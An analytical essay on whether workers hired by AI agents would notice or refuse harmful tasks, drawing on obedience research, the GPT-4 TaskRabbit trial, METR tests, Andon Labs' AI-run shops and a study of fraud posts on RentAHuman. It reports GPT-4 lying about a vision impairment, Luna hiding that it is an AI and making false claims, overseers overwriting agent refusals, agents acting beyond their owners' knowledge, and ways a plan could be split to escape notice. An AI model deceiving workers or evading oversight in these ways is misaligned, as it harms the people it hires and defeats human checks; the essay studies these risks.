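Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s suggest that an AI system has less influence over the people it hires because it cannot stand next to them. Milgram told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was working with Milgram, and the shocks were not real. In the best-known version, volunteers could hear the man's recorded protests through a wall, and 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts, according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*.

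In one variation of Milgram's experiment, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Only about a fifth of the volunteers went to the maximum voltage. Some told him they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% obeyed to the end. The distance between the experimenter and the participant was one of eight factors that influenced obedience.

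Other factors on their list weaken the human check, including how close the participant is to the victim and how directly the participant causes the harm. Milgram's volunteers knew who would suffer and pressed the switch themselves, even when the orders came by phone. When another person pressed the switch and the volunteer had only a supporting task, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Someone who buys a backpack for a stranger is far from the client but even further from the victim, so the telephone result alone probably overstates how readily such a worker would refuse.

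This kind of obedience has persisted since the 1960s. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a milder version of the experiment that stopped at 150 volts, and 36 of 40 participants in the usual role pressed every switch. The researchers expected people to obey less if they had first taught the "student" the material, and the results partly supported this. Workers on an errand seldom have that much contact with the person their work might harm.

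The volunteers who lied to Milgram over the phone agreed to a job and then didn't do it, a response that the four steps leave out. Online workers do this too, usually for the money. In the experiment by Christin and colleagues, 46.5% of the payment codes that workers submitted in the one-cent week were invalid, against about 15% in the one-dollar week. Bad work obstructs a harmful plan by accident, and a client can reduce it by paying more and asking for proof. RentAHuman workers, for example, send back time-stamped photographs, which would have exposed the volunteers who lied to Milgram.

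### Nurses, an invented drug and a familiar one

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) tested whether nurses would follow telephone orders during their ordinary work, whereas Milgram's volunteers did an unfamiliar task in a laboratory. A man the nurses had never met phoned their wards, said he was a doctor, and asked them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to act on such a call. An observer stopped 21 of the 22 nurses after they set out to give the drug, which was harmless and invented for the experiment.

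According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who complied had seen that the dose was too high but assumed that a doctor's order must be safe. The others had not noticed. A warning to read labels carefully might have helped the nurses who hadn't noticed, but not those who trusted the caller's expertise over the label.

Eleven years later, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar call and got nearly the opposite result. Only 2 of 18 nurses obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of study notes. This time the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well, and they were free to talk to colleagues, as they normally would be.

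A nurse who has given Valium many times recognises an excessive dose without looking it up and knows what it would do to the patient. As Simply Psychology explains, she can also justify defying the doctor by naming the harm. With an unfamiliar drug like Astroten, she can only point out that the order contradicts the label.

A colleague may know the drug or the caller when the nurse doesn't. Even a colleague who knows neither can confirm that the order sounds wrong, which makes it less awkward to refuse. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, credits these conversations with the drop in obedience. But Rank and Jacobson changed the drug and the chance to consult at the same time, so we can't tell from their result how much each contributed. JoVE also cites a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, in which the nurses who refused felt more personally responsible than those who complied.

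A person on a one-hour errand is closer to Hofling's nurses, because the worker may know nothing about the goods, has no colleagues at hand, and has a deadline. Workers also have little responsibility when their job is one small piece of something larger. But a client can't always avoid knowledgeable workers. A plan that needs a skilled step has to get past someone like a locksmith or a chemist, who can tell when a request within their own trade makes no sense. This protection is weaker when the work is novel. The lab worker in Yudkowsky's scenario, who mixes proteins that nobody has made before, is like a nurse asked to give the unfamiliar Astroten rather than the familiar Valium.

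Workers' chance to consult others depends more on how the work is organised than on what the work is. Staff at an AI-run shop can ask each other about a strange instruction. A worker hired alone through an app can post a question on a forum, but may have only minutes before somebody else takes the job. The client can also ask the worker to be discreet, often for a good reason such as a surprise party.

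People are poor judges of how they would behave in these situations. When Hofling's team described the phone call to other nurses and asked what they would do, those nurses did not expect many to comply, according to JoVE. Harris and Srinivasan's *Crowdsourcing and Ethics* describes a survey in which online workers were reluctant to do unethical tasks, followed by an experiment on what might lead them to violate privacy knowingly. A marketplace that asked its workers whether they would refuse harmful jobs would probably overestimate how many would refuse.

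### When the client argues back

Unlike Hofling's caller, who could rely on a title, an AI client usually has to rely on what it writes, and a worker with doubts may ask it for an explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how persuasive such a client could be. In its four experiments, 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader. In the three on British policy, the AI systems shifted opinions further than ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters did. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000.

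The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

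Most of the AI's advantage over the canvassers came from larger gifts, but a worker usually has to say yes or no. The share of people who gave anything is therefore more relevant to hiring, and it was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. If an AI client raised a 30% acceptance rate by the same amount, it would need to ask about 2.8 people on average, instead of 3.3, to find one who accepts, which hardly matters if workers are plentiful.

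The donors also had no reason to be suspicious, because the request was for pennies to a well-known charity. The AI persuaded them with facts about what the money could do. A worker who asks why a parcel has to be handed over in a car park, by contrast, is weighing a possible harm to someone else. The opinion experiments come a little closer to this situation, because some participants initially opposed the view their partner defended. Of these participants, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the kind of persuader. But no one risks arrest or any other loss by changing their mind about a policy.

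The long, fast messages that gave the AI systems their advantage may not suit a job chat either. The systems wrote almost 300 words per message, answered in under a second, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A client who sends 300 words explaining why a parcel is harmless might make the worker more suspicious, though nobody seems to have tested this.

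The finding about false claims applies more readily to hired workers. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were giving them inaccurate information. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A worker who questions a client to catch a lie will probably do no better, especially as the client's story concerns things that only the client knows. Persuasion may therefore be most useful to a client for calming people who would otherwise report the job, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure this.

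Persuasion can also wear off. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This makes no difference once a worker has finished the task, such as delivering a parcel, but if a plan runs for months, workers whom a client has persuaded have time to reconsider.

Two older experiments studied AI text that encouraged people to do wrong. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), participants could earn more by lying about a die roll, and some first read advice written by GPT-2, a primitive language model by today's standards. Advice to cheat greatly increased lying, even when people knew that an AI had written it, while advice to be honest had no effect. *Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023) similarly concluded that people use an AI's advice to justify lying when lying pays. Labelling the client as an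 AI would have done little to protect anyone in these experiments. Similarly, a worker who wants the money may use a cover story as an excuse without finding it convincing.

### Small stakes and whole requests

Payments in the online experiments ranged from one cent to a few dollars, and nobody came to serious harm. This could distort the results in either direction. Real crimes can pay hundreds or thousands of times as much, and the findings of Christin and colleagues suggest that more people would accept at higher pay. But real crimes can also lead to prison or somebody's death, and far more people might refuse if they understood that.

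Trust in researchers almost certainly made people more likely to accept the work in some of the experiments. Everyone who ran the unknown program had first clicked through a consent form for a research study. A criminal could have copied such a form, as Christin and colleagues argue, but workers who had completed dozens of real studies on the site had reason to trust this one. Milgram's volunteers may also have trusted Yale, but Hofling's nurses believed they were treating a real patient.

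The larger gap is that no experiment appears to have measured how often people detect a harmful plan from one piece of it. Köbis and colleagues showed people the whole dishonest instruction, and the nurses had both the order and the label in front of them. But when a plan is split into separate tasks, the worker sees only a harmless errand.

Lasecki and colleagues came closest, with the obviously fake credit card, but they recorded only whether workers finished the job, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results why people took part or declined. The workers who backed out when they saw the realistic card may have suspected theft or worried about getting into trouble themselves. Nobody knows how many of the 62.1% who handed over the text from the fake card wondered what it was for.

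A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could write a fictional plan, divide it into errands, and mix these with ordinary errands that resemble them. The ordinary errands are needed to show whether workers can pick out the suspicious jobs or simply distrust every job. Participants would have to be free to ask questions, turn the job down or report it, and some should see two or three pieces of the plan instead of one. The test would give the first measured reporting rate for harmless-looking jobs, and the calculation for twenty errands depends mostly on that rate.

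## Trials in which an AI system did the hiring

Nobody seems to have tested whether hired workers will do a harmless-looking part of a plan that would alarm most people if they saw all of it. One of the first trials of AI hiring, the TaskRabbit episode of 2023, came close by accident when a worker completed one such part.

### The worker and the CAPTCHAs

Researchers made several of the decisions credited to GPT-4 in a trial that involved hiring a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. In the popular version of the story, GPT-4 ran into the CAPTCHA, decided to hire someone to solve it, and fooled him by pretending to have poor eyesight. OpenAI published a short excerpt from the trial, which drew more attention than the evaluators expected. ARC Evals later released the transcript, which shows the researchers' part in those decisions.

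The researchers gave GPT-4 the objective of "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means acquiring resources, making copies of itself and coping with new obstacles. They also chose its specific task, which was to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, and get the login details from them. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher operated the browser for it, typing and clicking as GPT-4 instructed and describing each page in text.

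GPT-4 wrote the job description, which offered $20 and explained what 2Captcha does. The worker asked only whose email address to use, then opened the account and wrote back that it was done, all in about 15 minutes.

When GPT-4 tried to log in to the new account, it met another CAPTCHA. It planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot and he replied with the answer, but the site showed a second puzzle. Before GPT-4 sent him that one, he asked, with a laughing emoji, whether his client was a robot that couldn't solve the CAPTCHA.

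GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Without being told what to say, it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. He solved the second puzzle about five minutes later. GPT-4 left a review and a tip before going back to the login page, and by then the puzzle had expired. The researcher stopped the trial to avoid pressing the worker further, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

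The blogger thinkingaides, in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, objects that GPT-4 had already finished its assigned task when the hint prompted it to continue, and that a fair researcher would have stopped there. This is a reasonable complaint about how much initiative the popular story gives GPT-4, but it doesn't explain the lie, because the hint was only about who could solve the puzzle. It also makes little difference to what a worker might catch, since the worker saw the same messages regardless of whose idea it was to send them.

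He noticed that his client couldn't do an easy task, and he guessed the right reason. But he had nobody to ask except the client, whose answer sounded plausible. He had also logged his hour and asked for a review before the extra puzzles arrived, so he was doing a favour for a client who had yet to rate him. He became suspicious only after he had opened the account.

He arguably had a better clue from the start, because he could see from the job description what 2Captcha was for. A service that defeats tests for bots is especially useful to bots. But people who struggle with the puzzles might want it too, which is why the excuse about eyesight worked. Nothing in the description or the chat suggested that an AI was trying to copy itself, and probably no worker could have guessed that.

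One worker's acceptance is too little evidence to estimate how often workers would accept. The 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 3% to 100%. If this worker had refused, GPT-4 could have chosen another from a list.

### What agents no longer need people for

Later in 2023 the same group, by then called METR, tested four AI agents on 12 tasks that would help a system survive and spread without human control. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agents completed only the easiest ones. One agent had to use a fake email to get a consenting student's university password, but it researched a different person with the same name. The overseers generally intercepted messages to real people and sometimes played the recipients themselves. This made the tests safer, but the tests therefore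 produced no evidence about how real people would react.

One of the 12 tasks was to count the dogs in a photograph, and the researchers expected an agent to find software for the job or hand it to a person. An agent today can look at the picture itself. Luna, the Andon Labs agent that opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026, examines still images from the shop's security camera, places orders online and interviews people by voice. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* points out that this model was cheaper and less capable than the best one available that month, so Luna did not show the limit of what agents could do even then.

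Luna still needed people mostly for physical or legal work, such as setting up an internet router in the shop at 8 a.m. on a Sunday or signing the lease in ink. In 2023 GPT-4 needed a person even to get past a login page, so that person saw part of what it was doing online. As agents do more of the online steps themselves, the people they hire see less of what the agents are doing.

In 2025, before opening the shop, Andon Labs ran seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the agents in charge could pay the company for help with ordering and physical tasks such as restocking. The helpers worked for Andon Labs, so they knew who the client was and why it wanted the shelves filled. Anthropic reports that an agent in a related trial at its office lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue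 blazer.

### Hiring staff for Andon Market

The trial at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, was the first of these in which an agent, Luna, recruited strangers for regular jobs. As in the TaskRabbit trial, people made the decision to hire someone. Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease, opened bank and email accounts for Luna, and told it that one of its first priorities was to find somebody to run the shop day to day. Luna wrote the advertisement, set the pay and chose the candidates.

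More than 100 people applied, according to Luna. NBC News caught Luna making several false statements, but the figure is plausible for a shop job on Indeed. Luna held about 20 interviews over Google Meet with its camera off. According to the retail trade publication RetailWire, the interviews lasted between five and 15 minutes, and Luna did most of the talking. That left applicants little time to ask questions.

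The advertisement did not mention that an AI ran the shop. When someone at Andon Labs asked why, Luna said that this information "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna told applicants only if they asked. Several were wary of an AI interviewer, and one was confused about why Luna would not show its face. Felix Johnson, the new employee who had been wary of AI scams, left his interview "a little jarred" but impressed.

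RetailWire reports that about half of the applicants got job offers, which would be around ten people if it means those who were interviewed. Only two people took the work. It is unclear whether the others turned Luna down and, if they did, whether the AI was a factor or they just found a better job.

Luna may have been wrong to think that disclosing it was an AI would put people off. Brian Jabarian of the University of Chicago and Luca Henkel of Erasmus University Rotterdam randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. The AI disclosed what it was at the start of every call. Nearly 78% of applicants given the choice picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

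These were entry-level jobs in the Philippines, and people made the final hiring decisions, so nobody was agreeing to work for an AI. Still, the result suggests that many job seekers don't mind dealing with one. If so, a client would lose few workers by admitting that it is an AI.

GPT-4 lied when the worker asked whether it was a robot, whereas Luna disclosed that it was an AI "when directly asked", according to Andon Labs, as quoted by Good Morning America. This difference matters to workers, but Luna was not reliably honest. It told reporters that it had signed the lease and had ordered tea, though the shop sold none, and it offered to visit an art supplier's studio in person. Most of these look like errors rather than attempts to hide something, and Luna apologised by email for the tea story a few minutes later, but the person on the phone could not have told an error from an attempt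 to deceive.

Johnson also said he stayed because of the purpose of the work. He knew that an AI was watching, but in his view it was "just running a store", and he had plenty of experience helping to run stores. Because he saw the whole business, he could compare what the client wanted with work he knew well and correctly conclude that it was harmless.

### The painter who objected and finished the job

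Luna also needed a mural. It sent inquiries to several local sign painters through Yelp, attached pictures of a smiling moon that it had designed, and picked one of them. (The person it had tried to hire in Afghanistan was also a painter, probably chosen by mistake in a website's country menu.)

The painter Luna picked did not know at first that the client was an AI. The painter wrote to NBC News that the experience "felt a bit like a scam" and was never straightforward until they confronted Luna about it. They avoid using AI and oppose it for environmental reasons. They found the situation depressing and thought the people behind the shop were putting the city through self-serving experiments. They asked the reporters for anonymity because they feared Luna might retaliate.

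The worker then finished the mural, explaining, "I am just a worker trying to do a job". This is the clearest case in the trials of someone who noticed, asked, was told the truth, disapproved and carried on. It resembles the case of the Mechanical Turk worker who thought selling votes was wrong but did it once or twice.

However, the painter objected to the AI industry and to being misled, and the mural, a picture of a moon, harmed nobody. Someone who paints a mural for a client they dislike might well refuse to help hurt a person. The painter also told a national broadcaster what had happened, but only after the work was complete. If the job had been part of something harmful, that report might have helped investigators but would not have prevented the harm.

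### Working for an agent with a company behind it

As the legal employer of the shop's staff, Andon Labs guarantees their pay and gives them the usual legal protections. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

This makes it much easier to refuse an instruction. An employee who thinks an order from Luna is wrong can call the company and keep getting paid, and the person who answers can switch Luna off. A worker on a marketplace risks losing the fee and may be unable to reach any human behind the client. Any scrutiny the shop's staff gave Luna is therefore probably more than an agent would get elsewhere.

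Andon Labs' presence could also make people less careful. Christin and colleagues' participants had a consent form to reassure them, but staff at Andon Market have even better grounds for thinking that somebody responsible is in charge. They would be right, since Andon Labs capped Luna's spending at around $100,000 and approved significant purchases.

For everything smaller, human input depends mostly on Luna asking for it. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day on matters such as suppliers, prices and staff schedules, most without human input. Luna turns to a human "Board" when a tool breaks or when it is unsure about strategy. This works for an agent that means well and makes mistakes, but a misaligned agent would not ask for review of the decisions that most needed it.

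Luna also watches the staff through a security camera. It once saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour and added stricter rules to the staff handbook. Petersson called this dystopian. Milgram's experimenter lost influence when he gave his orders by telephone. A client with a camera in the room may regain some of that influence, although nobody has measured how much.

Staff can come to rely on the agent for permission, too. In June 2026, two psychiatry researchers from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised it, and the purchase took about two weeks of emails. This reliance on approval might keep an employee from doing something strange, but it could also lead them to do it once the agent approves.

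### Eggs, napkins and gloves in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona hires the staff and orders the stock, while human baristas make and serve the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that Swedish labour inspectors, who are among the strictest in Europe, examined the café and passed it. They were presumably checking working conditions, not the agent's purchases.

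Andon Labs' AI system, Mona, ordered 120 eggs in its first week of stocking a café in Stockholm, although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. These details come from Andon Labs' own account, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes at length in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

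The baristas then filled a shelf with Mona's stranger purchases, where customers could see it. It held 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and some industrial-sized bin bags. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista whom Mona had hired, said that ordering "isn't really her strong suit", in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

The baristas' actions are the best evidence in the trials that hired people will stand up to an AI. Within weeks of starting a new job, they spotted bad decisions, told their manager so, gave a good reason for rejecting a poor solution, and made the problem public. In Hofling's study, by comparison, nearly all the nurses obeyed.

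### Why spotting a blunder is easier than spotting a hidden harm

The baristas had advantages that a worker facing a concealed plan would lack. They knew what a café needs, so 120 eggs without a stove immediately looked wrong to them, just as too much Valium looked wrong to nurses who used it every day. All the deliveries also came to one address, where the same few people unpacked them. A client hiding a plan could send the gloves to one worker and the bin bags to another, so that neither delivery looked odd.

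Mona also ordered the eggs openly and discussed them when the staff objected. An agent trying to hide the purpose of an order would choose a believable quantity and prepare an explanation, and it might avoid ordering through the café at all.

Workers who happily mock a bad order may still keep quiet about one that frightens them, because speaking up is riskier. If the baristas are wrong to complain about eggs, they look a little silly, and if they are right, everybody benefits, including Mona's business. Somebody who suspects a crime has to accuse a client of something serious on thin evidence, and may lose the job or have to explain to the police why they took it.

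The baristas also acted only after everything on the shelf had arrived and Andon Labs had paid for it. This hardly matters for napkins, which the café can use up or send back. But when the delivery itself is the dangerous step, noticing it afterwards only helps to find out who was responsible. To prevent harm, the staff would have to see orders before Mona placed them, which would make them the agent's supervisors.

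A history of mistakes can even hide a dangerous order. Suppose Mona places ten odd orders a month by mistake, and an agent with a secret purpose adds one more a year. Staff who assume that every odd order is a mistake will be right 120 times out of 121. They would have no good reason to examine 3,000 gloves more closely than 6,000 napkins, so they would probably shelve the dangerous order with the others.

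As models make fewer mistakes, an odd order will become stronger evidence that something is wrong. But better models would also be better at making their orders look normal. Which effect is larger depends on whether the agent is trying to hide anything, and no agent in these trials appears to have tried to.

People outside the café also dealt with Mona's mistakes. Mona applied to the police for a permit for outdoor seating and attached a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. The officials had noticed a problem, but by refusing the application they also told Mona what to fix, much as the refusal in the earlier calculation led the client to reword the job.

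Suppliers had a harder time because when Mona made a mistake, it often sent them several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. Willison considers it unethical to take up the time of people who never agreed to join the experiment, and argues that a human operator should approve any action that affects outsiders. This rule would move the check from the hired worker to somebody who knows the agent's instructions and can see everything it does, but it would not help against a user who wants to cause harm.

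### How agents choose and manage the people they hire

Andon Labs has compared several models, but it tested the AI managers rather than their workers. The comparison began with the dismissal of one of Luna's employees, who in the summer of 2026 had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, once by 68 minutes when nobody else was there to open the shop. Luna had written a handbook with rules for this situation but had then lost track of it.

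Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules. Luna found them but at first proposed only a verbal warning. It recommended dismissal after the researchers pointed out that the employee had already received written warnings, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The company then replayed the situation three times with each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. In a further test, the much older GPT-4o chose dismissal in a fifth of its runs.

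The models were even more lenient in choosing a replacement. One applicant's history raised several concerns, including frequent job changes, which the models treated as broad experience. They recommended hiring this person in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21. Luna could not reach any of the referees, gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway, and again recommended hiring them, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. The hire fell through only because Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference.

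Bostrom's argument assumes an AI that can predict who would be suspicious and avoid them. The AI managers in these trials approved nearly everybody, which falls far short of that. They had no reason to look for unsuspicious people and might do better if they tried. But an agent that overlooks an applicant's obvious faults would probably also overlook signs that the applicant is likely to ask awkward questions or call the police.

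Lenient managers also put little pressure on their workers. Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off, so an employee who wanted to avoid an unpleasant task could probably have taken the day off. This advantage may not last, since the more capable models in the comparison enforced the rules more firmly. An agent that hires through a marketplace can also put pressure on workers without disciplining them, by withholding a good review or booking someone else next time.

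Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that the shop was still losing money by September 2026. The losses are weak evidence about whether an agent could use people for harm, because most harmful plans don't have to make a profit. They need a few jobs done correctly, and Luna managed plenty of those, getting the shop painted, stocked and staffed even though its judgement was poor and it needed regular reminders.

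### Harmful jobs that never reached a worker

None of these trials tested what people do when an AI asks them to take part in something dangerous. One reason is that the agents refuse such work. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune journalists send purchase requests to another of its agents, Vendo, and the journalists tried to make it fail. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms, and also marijuana, which is legal in Arizona, where the conference took place. It also rejected a request that one editor supported with a forged letter on the hotel's letterhead.

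If agents like Vendo do most of the hiring, workers will rarely see a harmful job, but whoever controls the software can get around an agent's refusals. In METR's 2023 tests, the agent in the password-stealing task refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. The overseers replaced each refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the agent usually continued. Those were older models, and a user who can reach a model only through a company's website cannot edit its output this way. But someone who runs a model on their own computers could remove its refusals, and then only the worker would be left to refuse.

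Outside trials, there seems to be no confirmed case from 2026 of an AI agent hiring a person for a harmful purpose of its own. The closest thing is Mehta and Deshkumar's inconclusive evidence that agents posted jobs without their owners' knowledge. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none happened, because a worker who did a small errand for such an agent would have had no reason to remember it, and the agent's owner might never have checked what it spent.

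Agents can also overstep without hiring anybody. The Next Web mentions one that removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list because the gym's software allowed it to. No worker saw the request or had a chance to object.

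## What job posts and applications on task marketplaces show

On an open marketplace, people can post jobs that an agent like Andon Labs' Vendo would refuse. The site's records show what these people wanted and how many workers applied. Only one study seems to have examined such records from a marketplace built for AI agents, and it covers about two weeks.

### 303 posts from RentAHuman's first weeks

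On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 job posts then visible through RentAHuman's public software interface. The oldest was from 5 February. Each record included the job description, the price, the account that posted the job, and the number of views, applications and places filled. Many jobs had places for more than one worker, and one social media job had 500.

The two researchers read all the posts separately and marked those they considered "security-relevant", which roughly means usable by an attacker. They discussed the 24 posts they disagreed about and counted a post as harmless if they still could not agree. They then sorted the security-relevant posts into six classes of abuse. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two people agree about everything, was 0.86 for the first step and 0.81 for the second. These scores are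 high, but they measure only how similarly two security researchers read the posts.

The site's server assigns account numbers according to how the client logs in, so they also show how each post reached the site and are hard to fake. Of the 303 posts, 204 came through the web page, 52 from software with an access key, and 47 through MCP. Clients therefore posted 99 jobs, or 32.7%, programmatically. The true share could be higher, because these records don't distinguish software that operates a web browser from a person.

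A person can write a job post and have a script send it, so programmatic posting doesn't prove that an AI agent decided to hire anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar argue from the timing that much of this posting was automated. About 42% of the programmatic posts followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 17% of the posts made through the web page, and one account put up 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. But a script sending out jobs that somebody had prepared earlier would produce the same pattern.

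A few enthusiasts account for much of the 32.7% programmatic share. The 99 programmatic posts came from 28 accounts, and the five busiest wrote 49 of them. After the first five days, the share fell to 24.3%.

### What the dubious posts asked for

| Class of abuse | Posts | Example | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Create Gmail accounts and register them with Google Voice, a phone service | $13 |
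| Impersonation | 4 | Take somebody else's place in job interviews and daily team meetings | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | Phone a public library and confirm its opening hours | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account | $1 |
| Help with passcodes | 1 | Assist with one-time passcodes | $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Sign up to a cryptocurrency exchange through the client's link | $4 |

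The median price for all jobs on the site, including harmless ones, was $25 per worker after Mehta and Deshkumar removed two joke posts offering about a million dollars each. Their abstract presents that figure as the median price of this abuse, but most of the dubious work was cheaper.

Workers applied for this work in large numbers. A post asking for bulk account creation drew 87 applications. Another drew 35 by offering $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, which Mehta and Deshkumar recognise as a standard way to recruit money mules, people who move money for a criminal, knowingly or not. The post about one-time passcodes, the short codes that banks and websites send to a customer's phone to confirm a login, drew 79, and a post related to the impersonation job drew 72. All four exceeded the median of 29 applications across the 303 posts.

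Nobody counted the workers who read these posts and decided not to apply, but view counts give a rough idea for the bulk account job. It had 841 views and 87 applications, or about one application for every ten views, compared with about one for every nineteen across the whole site. Readers were therefore not avoiding it more than other jobs. It paid $15 and had 15 places, with almost six applicants for each.

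The other 754 views can't be counted as refusals. One person may have viewed the post several times, and the job was open only to people in the United States, while the site's workers come from all over the world. Some viewers presumably recognised a fraud and moved on, but the records don't distinguish them from viewers who lived abroad or wanted more money.

The view count does give some evidence about reporting. The earlier calculation assumed that 5% of people who refuse a suspicious job report it. If the 754 views came from 754 people who all refused, about 38 of them would have reported the post, yet it stayed up. Either far fewer people report this kind of job, or RentAHuman did not act on the reports. Mehta and Deshkumar favour the second explanation, at least in part, because posts that asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords remained visible throughout and moderation appeared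 to be absent.

However, the public interface returns only posts that nobody has hidden or deleted, which limits this conclusion. If a worker had reported a job and the site had removed it, the job would not be among the 303. Any reported jobs in the data are therefore ones the site had left up.

Hardly any of this work took place in the physical world. Workers could do 91.7% of the jobs remotely, and most of the abuse was creating accounts, clicking and phoning. In the most worrying exception, the poster wanted someone skilled in searching public information to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person. The records are much better evidence that people will apply to help with petty online fraud than that they would help to hurt someone.

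### Why nearly every client was labelled human

Each record has a field for the type of client, which was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 posts and "other" or "founder" for the remaining three. Mehta and Deshkumar report that all 99 programmatic posts were labelled "human", although they also describe an automated account labelled "other". The field is set to "human" by default and almost nobody changes it, so the label is not evidence that clients were lying.

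A worker still can't tell from the post whether a person or a program will read the result. The client's display name doesn't help, since one account posted as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". RentAHuman's "certified" badge appeared on several of the dubious posts. Like the clean virus scan that reassured workers in the experiment by Christin and colleagues, the badge gave people a reason for trust that had little to do with whether the job was safe.

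The label identifying a client as a person or an AI agent matters most when an agent has overstepped and its user is honest, because a worker who believes the client is a person has no reason to look for the agent's owner. RentAHuman could have shown workers the correct label, at least for posts submitted programmatically, because its server had recorded how each post arrived.

### Harmless posts and numbers that disagree

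Some of the posts the researchers coded as security-relevant look trivial. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance posts were the requests to phone a library. Another post was the request for a cold soft drink for a man in Barcelona, and another asked for photographs of a glacier with location data attached. Mehta and Deshkumar reason that the same methods would work on a more sensitive target, but the same is true of most errands. Without the library calls and the drink, the six classes contain 27 posts instead of 35, or about 9% of the total.

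The library posts may have been an unfinished experiment. At least one told workers to submit their answers to an address beginning 127.0.0.1, which refers to the computer being used, so a worker who followed the instruction would have sent the library's opening hours to their own machine. A competent spy would have noticed that no answers were arriving. Mehta and Deshkumar take the address as a sign of automation, and it probably is one.

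Several figures in the study are inconsistent. The six classes add up to 35 posts, but the researchers treated 51 as abuse when they tested simple screening rules. Every security-relevant post was supposed to receive a class, so at least 16 are missing from the classification. The abusive share of posts on the site is 12% by the first count and 17% by the second.

The text gives a total of 50,953 applications, but a table that breaks them down by channel gives 29,953. The table is probably right, because its rows add up to its total and it matches the reported conversion rate. The difference is exactly 21,000, which suggests a typing error.

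A larger problem is the statement that 295 of the 303 jobs (97.4%) were at least partly filled. This can't be correct, since 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The 295 almost certainly refers to filled places, out of 12,049 across all the jobs. Clients would then have filled about 2.4% of the places, though the table gives 0.8%. On either figure, hardly any applicants were hired.

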